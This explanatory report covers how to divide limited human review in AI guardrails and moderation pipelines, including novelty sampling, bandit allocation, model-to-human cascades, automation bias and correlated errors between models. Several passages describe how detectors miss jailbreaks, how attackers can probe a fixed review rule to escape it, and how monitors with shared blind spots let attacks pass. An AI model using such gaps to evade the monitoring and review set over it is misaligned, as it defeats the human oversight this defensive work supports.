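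In their method, experts reviewed the highest-scoring files that remained after antivirus products had identified much of the malware and the detector had automatically labelled its most confident finds as malicious. All other files entered the training data as harmless, so a review changed a label only if it found malware. At a 0.1% false positive rate, this combination of automatic labelling and expert review detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling, which picks the most uncertain files for review. A company that also treats unreviewed items as harmless in training has a similar reason to review items that score somewhat above the middle of the range.

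Every antivirus product had at first missed 6,873 of the malware files. With 80 reviews a day, the detector also caught 44% of these files at a 1% false positive rate, so a model trained on older malware could detect some new malware.

The experiment simulated its experts by revealing labels from scans at least eight months after a file first appeared. When the simulated experts caught only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, detection fell from 89% to 82%. The study left the detection of new malware families to future work.

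It does show how easily a test can hide the value of finding an attack early. Without any reviews, the detector's measured detection rate rose from 72% to 91% when the researchers trained it on labels that became available only months later. A test that uses such labels assumes that somebody has already found the first example.

Google had to divide expert time among nearly the same aims as the five rules in its system for catching fraudulent and harmful ads. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) lists the aims as catching hard cases, improving the models, spotting new trends, reviewing ads that many people see, and measuring performance without bias. The team tried to combine these aims into one score for each ad, but couldn't work out how to weigh them against one another or, in some cases, how to measure them.

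Instead, they divided ads by language and then into new ads, recently blocked ads and all other active ads. Within each group, they sorted ads into bins by the models' estimated probability of a violation and decided how many to review from each bin. Reviewing ads from the middle bins helped with training, reviewing ads from the high bins helped catch violations, and reviewing some ads from every bin covered the rest.

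Within a bin, the system ranked ads by

priority = number of times shown ÷ random number between 0 and 1

and reviewed those at the top. An ad shown 10,000 times that draws 0.5 has a priority of 20,000. An ad shown 100 times beats it only by drawing less than 0.005, which is unlikely but possible. The method keeps enough information about the draw to correct the estimates afterwards.

Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this increased the "effective impact" of the experts by 50% and made unbiased measurements available about ten times sooner. Sculley and colleagues don't define effective impact, so the 50% figure is hard to apply to another system. The group for new ads is simpler than a novelty filter because it depends only on an ad's age. Every request to an AI model is new in that sense, so the nearest equivalent would be requests from new accounts or customers.

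Google's experts could also search for ads similar to a newly discovered attack and write a rule by hand, which could be in service within minutes of the discovery. Such rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact, but they covered the period before a model could learn the attack.

### A worked split of 500 reviews

Suppose the company randomly selects 300 requests for review from the middle band, 100 from the 5,000 low-scoring requests that its novelty filter flags, 50 from the high band and 50 from the whole low band.

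The 300 middle-band reviews find about 135 missed attacks a day, compared with 225 if all 500 reviews went to that band. The 50 high-band reviews correct two or three wrongful blocks a day. The 50 random low-band reviews find an attack about once in 100 days and are mainly for measurement.

As before, a new family sends 100 attacks a day and the filter catches 80 of them. If the company reviews n of the 5,000 flagged requests, the chance that at least one belongs to the new family is about

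1 − (1 − n ÷ 5,000)⁸⁰

For 100 reviews, this is 80%. A filter ten times worse would still flag 5,000 requests but catch only 8 of the family's attacks, so the exponent would be 8.

| Borderline reviews | Novelty reviews | Missed attacks found in the middle band | Chance of meeting the new family that day | Chance with a filter ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 135 | 80% | 15% |
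| 200 | 200 | 90 | 96% | 28% |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | nearly 100% | 57% |

With the good filter, the first 100 novelty reviews provide most of the possible benefit. Using all 500 raises the chance by 20 percentage points but gives up all 135 attacks.

The worse filter can be a reason to do more novelty reviews, even though each one is less productive, because new families go undiscovered for longer. With 100 novelty reviews a day, the average wait for a first example is 1.2 days with the good filter and 6.7 days with the worse one. Doubling the reviews to 200 shortens these waits to about 1.0 and 3.6 days.

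Suppose that a rule based on the first example of a new attack family would block 90 attacks a day, and that a new family arrives every four days, as at Sangfor. If the company doubles its novelty reviews, reviewers find 45 fewer attacks a day among borderline cases, or 180 fewer per new family. The change isn't worth making with the good filter, since it blocks only about 19 more attacks per family, but it probably is with the worse filter, where it blocks about 280 more. This comparison counts finding a past attack as equal to blocking a future one, which likely undervalues novelty reviews for a guardrail, because the model has already answered the attacks that reviewers find.

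The shorter wait is worth much less if attackers abandon a technique within a day or two. A filter can also miss so many new attacks that no number of reviews will help. *AdaptiveGuard* recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreak prompts in its own tests. But when Ming and colleagues tried its detector on their six threats, it flagged none of the examples of the two kinds of misinformation, which looked like ordinary text, and only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four. Before deciding how many reviews to give its filter, a company should test the filter on attacks that its staff found some other way.

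The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who sees one example will recognise it as new. Sangfor's filter groups flagged conversations and sends a group to staff only when it has at least 30 members. If all of the new family's flagged attacks fell into one group, that group would reach 30 members on the first day with the good filter and on the fourth with the worse one. Staff would then see a clear pattern, but a family with only a few attacks could stay below 30 members for weeks.

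### Letting past results set the split

A company could avoid choosing these numbers by using a bandit algorithm, which would shift reviews towards whichever stream has performed best. The hard part is choosing how to measure performance. If the measure is the number of confirmed violations, the algorithm will assign nearly all reviews to the high band, where 95% of requests are attacks that the guardrail has already blocked.

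A point for each wrong automatic decision is a better reward, but it still works against the search for new attacks. Borderline reviews earn 0.45 points on average, high-band reviews 0.05, novelty reviews 0.016 and random low-band reviews 0.0002. A standard bandit called UCB1 always picks the stream with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of reviews so far and n is the number from that stream. The second term makes the algorithm return occasionally to streams it has neglected.

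With these rewards, about 90 of the first month's 15,000 reviews would go to the novelty stream, most of them in the first week. By the third week it would get about one review a day. If a new family arrived then, the chance of a reviewer seeing it on its first day would be less than 2%, compared with 80% under the fixed split. The algorithm would be working as designed, because a novelty review does find fewer wrong decisions, but the reward doesn't count the thousands of later attacks that one of those finds could stop.

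The company could give extra points for the first example of a new family. If that example counted as much as 100 ordinary finds, a novelty review would be worth 1.6 points on the day a new family arrived, but almost nothing when no new family had arrived or once the family was known. An algorithm that learns from past averages would tend to react late to such changes. Sculley and colleagues rejected bandit algorithms for a related reason, citing earlier research that found them poorly suited to choosing training data while the models keep changing.

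It would be safer to guarantee minimums, for example 100 reviews for the novelty stream and 50 for the random stream, and let the algorithm divide the other 350. Lykouris and Weng's separate queue for informative posts protects learning similarly.

### Estimating what reviewers haven't seen

It would be easier to set that minimum if the company knew how much of its attack traffic came from families it had never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an approximate answer:

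share of attacks from unseen families ≈ families seen exactly once ÷ attacks reviewed

Suppose reviewers draw 200 attacks at random from all attacks and sort them into families. If 12 families appear exactly once, the estimated share of attacks from families reviewers haven't seen is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. With 1,600 attacks a day, that is about 96 attacks. Each of the 12 attacks that were alone in their family would have revealed a new family if reviewers had drawn it last, so a new family would have turned up in 12 of the 200 possible last draws.

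The result is a share of attacks and doesn't give the number of unseen families, since those 96 attacks could all come from one family or each from a different one.

The estimate works only if every attack is equally likely to enter the sample, and prioritised review can make it too low or too high. If all the sampled attacks come from the middle band, a family that always scores 0.02 will never appear, so the estimate will be too low. If reviewers take one request from each cluster, nearly every family will appear exactly once, and the formula will give a figure close to 100% even if the company has known all of those families for years.

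Weighting each attack by its inclusion probability doesn't fully fix this. The weights can correct a total, but whether a family appears once, twice or never depends on how heavily reviewers sampled the part of the traffic where it occurs. The company could instead make a separate estimate for each band from the random reviews within it. The 135 attacks from the middle band are enough for a rough estimate there. In the low band, where an unseen family is most likely to be, 50 random reviews a day would take more than 50 years to find 200 attacks.

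A uniform sample of all traffic has nearly the same problem. At 500 reviews a day, collecting 200 attacks would take about 250 days, and by then some attack families would have disappeared and others would have arrived. For this guardrail, Good–Turing is more useful for checking the bands where attacks are common than for sizing the novelty stream.

### Why attackers make some randomness worthwhile

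Attackers can gradually work out what a fixed selection rule misses by sending many requests and watching which accounts the company warns or suspends. If the company reviews only the top of a ranking, it never reviews anything below the cut-off. Sculley and colleagues worried in 2011 that advertisers might test a public system to learn how its model worked, and they thought human review made such testing less effective.

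If some reviews are chosen at random, no kind of request is certain to escape review, even if attackers know the rule. But the 50 random reviews of the low band offer little protection by themselves. Each request has about a one in 20,000 chance of review, so these reviews would include an attack from the family with 100 attacks a day about once every 200 days.

Random selection is more useful within the priority streams. If reviewers always took the 100 requests with the highest novelty scores, attackers could avoid review by making their requests slightly less unusual. If reviewers draw 100 at random from the 5,000 flagged requests, each has a 2% chance of review, and if 80 of them belong to one attack family, reviewers will probably see at least one on the first day. The company loses a little efficiency if the highest-scoring requests are the most informative, but it can recover some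 of that by giving those requests a higher but not certain chance of selection.

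## Which items still need a person when a model can review

The limit of 500 reviews a day applies only to people. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a comment for $0.000025 per comment. At that price, the hypothetical company could check all 1,000,000 daily requests for $25, or somewhat more if they were longer than comments. Large language models cost 10 to 1,000 times as much, but the company could still afford to use them on the 2,000 requests in the upper two bands.

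Some argue that models should do most of the reviewing while people check samples of their verdicts. Pinterest already measures prevalence this way, and Meta moved about half of its human review requests to language models in 2025. Others argue that a person should decide whenever the policy is unclear or a mistake would do serious harm, however accurate the model is on average. Both sides would let a model delete obvious spam, but they disagree about whether a model that is right 97% of the time should be allowed to suspend a hospital's account, for example.

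### From classifier to model to person

The usual arrangement is a cascade. A small classifier scores every item and decides the clearest cases, a language model reads the rest along with the policy and any context, and people review the items the language model can't decide.

The middle stage is useful because simple filters make mistakes that are obvious to anyone who reads the whole sentence. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities. In one community, a bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". In 93% of the disputed cases that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed a comment and a moderator then restored it.

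Google has used a language model to review image ads, as Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. Running the model on every image would have taken too much computing power, so the system works in four steps:

1. It picks images that resemble known violations, come from accounts with past violations, or get high scores from ordinary classifiers.
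2. It drops duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label, then samples the rest for variety.
3. The language model labels the remaining images, using a prompt that policy experts wrote and tested.
4. The system copies each label to nearly identical images, and uses the new labels to pick candidates for the next round.

Qiao and colleagues ran this on 400 million images from 30 days, for a policy on sexual content. The language model reviewed only about 400,000 of them. Copying the labels doubled the number of ads marked as violations, and the system labelled about twice as many images as an ordinary model, with higher precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated the policy.

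A wrong label also spreads to every near-copy, so it makes sense for people to check the labels that cover the most ads. The system could easily miss a new kind of violation from a new account, because its first step looks for similarity to known violations and violators.

### When a model's verdict can stand

A cascade needs a rule for when to accept the model's verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one with a statistical guarantee. The paper used models to judge which of two chatbot answers or summaries was better, with the aim of matching the majority of human annotators.

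The user first chooses a target, such as 90% agreement between the model and people, and collects human verdicts on a calibration set of perhaps 500 items. The procedure starts with a very high confidence cut-off and lowers it in steps. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the model's disagreement rate, and it stops before that limit passes 10%.

Suppose 300 calibration items are above the cut-off and the model disagrees with people on 20 of them. That is 6.7%, with an upper limit of about 9%, so the cut-off passes. A lower cut-off lets in 400 items with 36 disagreements. The measured rate is 9%, which looks acceptable, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure keeps the higher cut-off. The guarantee is

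P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement, here 10%. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set. Jung and colleagues also set δ at 10%.

If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the item moves to a stronger one. If the last model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and in moderation a person would take over. To measure confidence, the researchers prompted each model several times with examples of different people's past choices and averaged the answers.

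In a test on real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every item. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of runs when its cut-off was set from the measured disagreement rate, without the upper limit.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration items come from the same distribution as the items the model will judge. Attackers have a strong incentive to break that assumption. Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift, using answers from chatbots that were not in the calibration set, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. New jailbreaks could shift the distribution much more.

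Like accuracy, overall agreement is a poor target when violations are rare. The hypothetical company would need a separate guarantee for "harmless" verdicts, and 500 labels are too few to make that guarantee useful. Even if the model and people agreed on all 500 calibration items from the low band, the upper limit on disagreement would be nearly 0.5%, or about 4,600 requests a day.

#### Adding the cost of a mistake

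Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, base the decision on cost. They train a small model to estimate the chance that a language model's verdict is wrong, using signals such as the probabilities behind its answer and its stated confidence. If human reviewers are always right, a person should take the case when

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

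The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, which they estimated from the revenue lost when customers leave. With well-calibrated estimates, human review would be worth the cost only if the model had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. However, the cut-offs they fitted to data were usually closer to 50%. Their method had a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty.

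The same formula can justify much more human review. If a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a review, a person should review every item with more than a 0.1% chance of a mistake. The two views of human review therefore differ partly in the cost they assign to a mistake. Counting only the revenue lost when customers leave omits most of the harm to someone who unfairly loses an account or is threatened.

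### How "borderline" changes meaning

Once a language model reviews the items near the classifier's threshold, a middling score is no longer enough reason to send an item to a person. People instead review the items where the language model has low confidence or its decision differs from the classifier's. These aren't necessarily the items that people find hard.

Yadav tested this on 142,658 comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. The model's lack of confidence was no better than chance at picking out the comments that most divided the raters, with an AUROC of 0.46. For example, one comment sarcastically thanked someone for showing their "lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a 96% chance of being toxic, but only 59% of raters called it toxic.

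Asking the model narrower questions worked better. Yadav had it judge separately whether each comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on. Its average uncertainty across six such questions had an AUROC of 0.75. The advantage was much smaller on a set of 435 comments (0.61 compared with 0.56), and specialised toxicity classifiers didn't benefit.

However, the model's ordinary confidence was better for finding automatic decisions that were likely to be harmful. Wrongful removals and missed violations do different amounts of harm, so the most harmful decisions don't always involve the comments that split raters most evenly. A company probably needs both measures, because one experienced reviewer may be enough for a potentially harmful decision under a clear rule, while a comment that divides people needs several reviewers or a better rule.

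*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes a related method based on how several models disagree as well as how much. The method was better than simpler measures at finding items that divided annotators, but it still needs to be tested with human reviewers.

The Reddit data suggest that language models are least useful on the cases where moderators contradict each other. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a community's rules and a comment, and compared their verdicts with the final decision. These are the F1 scores, averaged over approvals and removals, for Llama 70B, the best of the six:

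| Type of case | F1 score |
|---|---|
| People handled it without dispute | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed among people only | about 0.51 |

Half the test cases ended in removal, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The models did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, so disagreement among people wasn't the only difficulty. The models also didn't see the conversation around the comment, and most of the communities were political or controversial. The newest frontier models might do better, but the test gives little reason to let a model of this kind settle disagreements between moderators.

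### When the consequences are serious

OpenAI describes human review at several points, mostly after an automated flag. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context. For child sexual abuse, experts review material only when a classifier has flagged it, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. This limits how much private material people read, but abuse the classifier misses won't reach an expert this way.

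OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two other arrangements. When staff use the model internally, automated monitoring pages people who can stop a task. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from outside users flagged as potentially high-risk. This restriction can take effect without a person judging each request.

Anthropic's published figures show why it would be hard to have a person decide every ban. It banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 650 people working eight hours every day. Reviewing the appeals, about 2,200 a day, would take about 23 people at the same rate. A company in this position can reasonably let software issue bans that the company can undo, provided people judge the appeals. A report to the police is much harder to take back, so a person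 should review it before the company sends it.

The EU has a similar rule for social platforms. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except most small ones, to let users complain about moderation decisions. The platform can't decide these complaints by automation alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Someone whose report the platform rejected can also complain, so the duty covers posts left up as well as posts removed.

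The first decision can still be fully automatic, and a language model can help handle the complaint. The article doesn't specify how closely staff must examine each case. If an employee approves a machine-written rejection every 12 seconds, the supervision probably adds little. The duty applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

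### How many people should label a hard item

Human review depends on the reviewers' judgement, and reviewers often disagree on hard items. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a test of a system that generates personalised content, two people reviewed 144 records and disagreed 120 times about whether there was a violation, although one record could contain several disagreements. A third reviewer settled the disputes without seeing the first two reviewers' scores or a language model's verdicts.

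More labels help if each reviewer is more likely right than wrong and they judge independently:

| Chance that one reviewer is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two independent labels are a sensible starting point for a borderline item, with a third only if the first two differ. This always produces the same verdict as a majority of three but takes less time. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, 18% of items need the third label. An item with severe consequences might justify five labels.

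Extra labels won't help if reviewers are evenly split because the policy is unclear. Two careful people will sometimes disagree even under a clear rule, so one split verdict doesn't show that the policy is unclear. To check, a company could have a pair of reviewers label each of ten similar items, and send the issue to its policy writers if the pairs disagree on at least four. This test would flag about 83% of rules that split reviewers evenly, and would wrongly flag about 9% of clear rules that reviewers apply with 90% accuracy.

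The language model can help sort these cases. Bachar and colleagues let it return "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". When evidence is missing, such as when a video frame is unclear, the item goes to a senior reviewer. A gap in the definition leads to a change in the guidelines or to more training data.

Reviewers' experience may matter as well as their number. When one Reddit moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The difference is small, but it gives some support for sending disputes to senior staff.

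### What reviewers see before they decide

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may accept it without question, a tendency known as automation bias. Google's experience with long videos suggests that this risk depends on what the machine shows. Reviewers can't watch all of a long video or remember hundreds of detailed rules, so they miss brief violations. In *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (2022), Deodhar, Ma and colleagues tested hints that showed reviewers where to look.

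The first version graphed classifier scores along the video's timeline. The second marked specific segments with the rule each might break, and reviewers could accept or reject each mark. Two ordinary reviewers judged each video, and a more experienced reviewer's verdict served as the correct answer.

On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised precision by about 10% and recall by about 1% compared with no hints. Adding the marked segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by about 6%. The graphs cut review time by 20% for violating videos longer than 30 minutes. The segments added 3% to review time, but reviewers marked 24% more violations per video.

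Deodhar and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. The system's target was for at least 40% of its suggested segments to be correct, but reviewers accepted only 35%, and 56% of the violations they marked didn't overlap with any suggestion. However, reviewers could accept 35% of suggestions overall while still accepting some wrong ones and rejecting some correct ones. The paper describes the experts as "looking beyond" the hints, which suggests that the experts could see the hints too. If so, the test would not detect any mistake that the hints led both reviewers and experts to make.

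Reviewers have much less to do when a model labels an item "violation, 96%" than when it gives a hint such as "check minute 14" and leaves them to judge what happens there. Companies could ask reviewers for a first verdict before revealing the model's. They could also show reviewers the arguments on both sides. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one model argues that an item breaks the rules, another defends it and a third decides. A person could make that decision instead of the third model.

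The survey also describes reviewers as often working under high cognitive load because they face large volumes of flagged content and complex, changing policies. Alipour and colleagues cite research on burnout among volunteer moderators. A cascade reduces the volume but could make the remaining work more tiring, because it removes the easy items. If a plain request takes one minute to review and a disputed one takes three, staff can review only about 167 disputed requests in the time they would need for 500 plain ones.

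Models can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material by deciding the clearest cases, and grouping copies of an image spares reviewers from seeing it repeatedly. Disturbing items may still make up a larger share of what reviewers see if the company sends them every severe case. The company should plan for shorter shifts and fewer reviews per person, and not treat the time the model saves as spare capacity.

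### Does agreement between models prove anything?

If the language model has the same blind spots as the classifier, both will pass the same attacks and no person will see them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate the number of independent models that would provide as much information:

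effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues ran five small models with two prompts each and counted each combination as a separate model. The errors of these ten had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

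Suppose two models are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong on 0.75% of the items where they agree. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would be wrong on about 5% of those items. Agreement would still reduce the error rate, but by much less than if the errors were independent.

A small classifier and a large language model might share fewer errors, but the evidence is mixed. When Hossain and colleagues paired frontier models with small open-weight ones, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), however, found that language models repeated nearly all of one cheap decision model's confident errors when grading work against a rubric, and that combining the two in a cascade helped only a little. The overlap would probably be larger if a company trained its classifier on the language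 model's labels.

None of these studies measured a classifier and a language model on a guardrail's live traffic, so a company has to measure for itself how much their errors overlap. It can use blind audits, in which people label a random sample of the items on which the models agree, without seeing either verdict. Mixing in disputed items keeps reviewers from guessing that the models agreed.

Suppose the hypothetical company's models agreed on 1,700 of the 2,000 requests in the upper two bands. If the error rate on those 1,700 were 5%, auditing 100 of them a day would find about five mistakes a day. After a week, the company would know the rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, which is easily enough to rule out 0.75%. Of the other 400 daily reviews, 300 would go to the requests on which the models disagreed and 100 to novelty or random review.

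Blind audits are much less effective in the low band, where 100 random reviews a day find an attack about once every 50 days. Having the language model read all 998,000 low-scoring requests would help only if it recognised attacks that the classifier missed and raised very few false alarms. Even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real attacks in that band.

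Human reviewers can have blind spots too. A reviewer who has never seen a coded phrase may pass it just as the models did, and hiding the models' verdicts won't help. Adding known attacks to the audit queue, including some that only the red team has seen, would show how many the reviewers catch.
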